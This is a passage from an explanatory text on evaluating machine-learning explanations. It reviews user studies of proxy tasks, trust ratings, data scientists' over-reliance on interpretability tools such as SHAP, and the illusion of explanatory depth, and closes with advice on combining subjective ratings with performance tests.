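The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results. People doing the prediction task preferred the similar plates, which were also the better explanation for catching errors, so the findings do not mean that a prediction task always leads designers to the wrong choice. But a designer could not have told from people's predictions which explanation was better, because the predictions were equally accurate with both. The AI was simulated, so the study is better evidence of how people use explanations than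 of how they read a complete model.

Ratings of trust can be much less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model after seeing misleading explanations as after seeing truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Data scientists who misread their tools

Technical training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists about common difficulties in their work. They then gave 11 others a model that used 1994 US census data to predict incomes, along with a tool for inspecting it and a printed tutorial. Six had a generalised additive model, a readable type similar to the pneumonia model. The other five had a model made of many decision trees, which they inspected with SHAP, a program that divides each prediction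 among the inputs.

The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, which made the predictions jump at that age. A data scientist looking at the graph for age could have seen the spike and asked what caused it.

| Problem | Identified by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
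| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 applied to current data | 10 of 11 |
| How to improve the model, from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Most participants dealt with the last two problems, but the questions raised those problems directly. For instance, the researchers asked whether the 1994 model would work well on current data. For the other four, they asked only how an input was related to income, so the data scientists had to notice the problem themselves. The figures show that a data scientist can miss a fault even while looking at a graph of it, but they do not show whether the tools helped, because nobody worked without one.

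Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, they found that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools produced visualisations and were publicly available. Few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Participants leaned towards deploying models even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

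### Perceived understanding before and after a test

People often discover how little they understand something only when they have to explain it. Most of us think we know how a bicycle works until someone asks for the details. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people can name the parts of something and assume they also know how the parts work together. Another is that people can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they know at once whether they can name a capital city.

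Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for this illusion with 40 people whom they observed and 107 online workers. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. The model was a random forest of 100 trees, which used seven facts about each request and was right 83 per cent of the time. Shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants' sense of understanding the model fell once they had to answer questions about it.

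The explanations may encourage the illusion because each one is simple and covers a single borrower. If an officer sees that large debts counted against Mr Hale, she may conclude that the model always penalises debt. The loan list refuses him because of his debts, but it would approve someone with the same debts and five years in the job. The officer would be right about his case, but she might not notice that she was wrong about the model until she had to predict its output for somebody else.

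People may rate their understanding lower after a test because their first rating was too high, or because a hard test discouraged them even though they understood the model well. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the ratings with the test marks. If officers with high marks lower their ratings as much as those with low marks, the test may just have made them less confident.

### What ratings are good for

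A bank or hospital can learn some of what it needs to know only by asking people what they think of a model. The doctors in Kononenko's study might have been able to apply the short rules perfectly, but they rejected them, so a comprehension score would not have predicted whether hospital staff would use the model. Finding a rule implausible can also be a useful warning, as it was with the asthma rule for pneumonia patients.

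Ratings can also reflect effort. In Lage and colleagues' decision-set experiments, people's ratings of difficulty broadly followed how long they took to answer. When nearly everyone passes a test, as in *How Simple Can It Get?*, ratings may reveal differences in ease of use that the test scores don't. An officer who uses a list all day may care about such a difference even if it never causes a mistake.

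High ratings are weaker evidence that people have learned anything, including when the ratings come from language models, as in the fault-finding study of Ai and colleagues (2025). Buçinca and colleagues recommend using subjective measures to complement performance measures, not to replace them. A bank could ask officers how well they understand the loan list, have them predict its output for applicants such as Mr Hale, and then ask again. Officers with low marks need more training, and those among them who still rate their understanding highly after the test are the least likely to ask for it.
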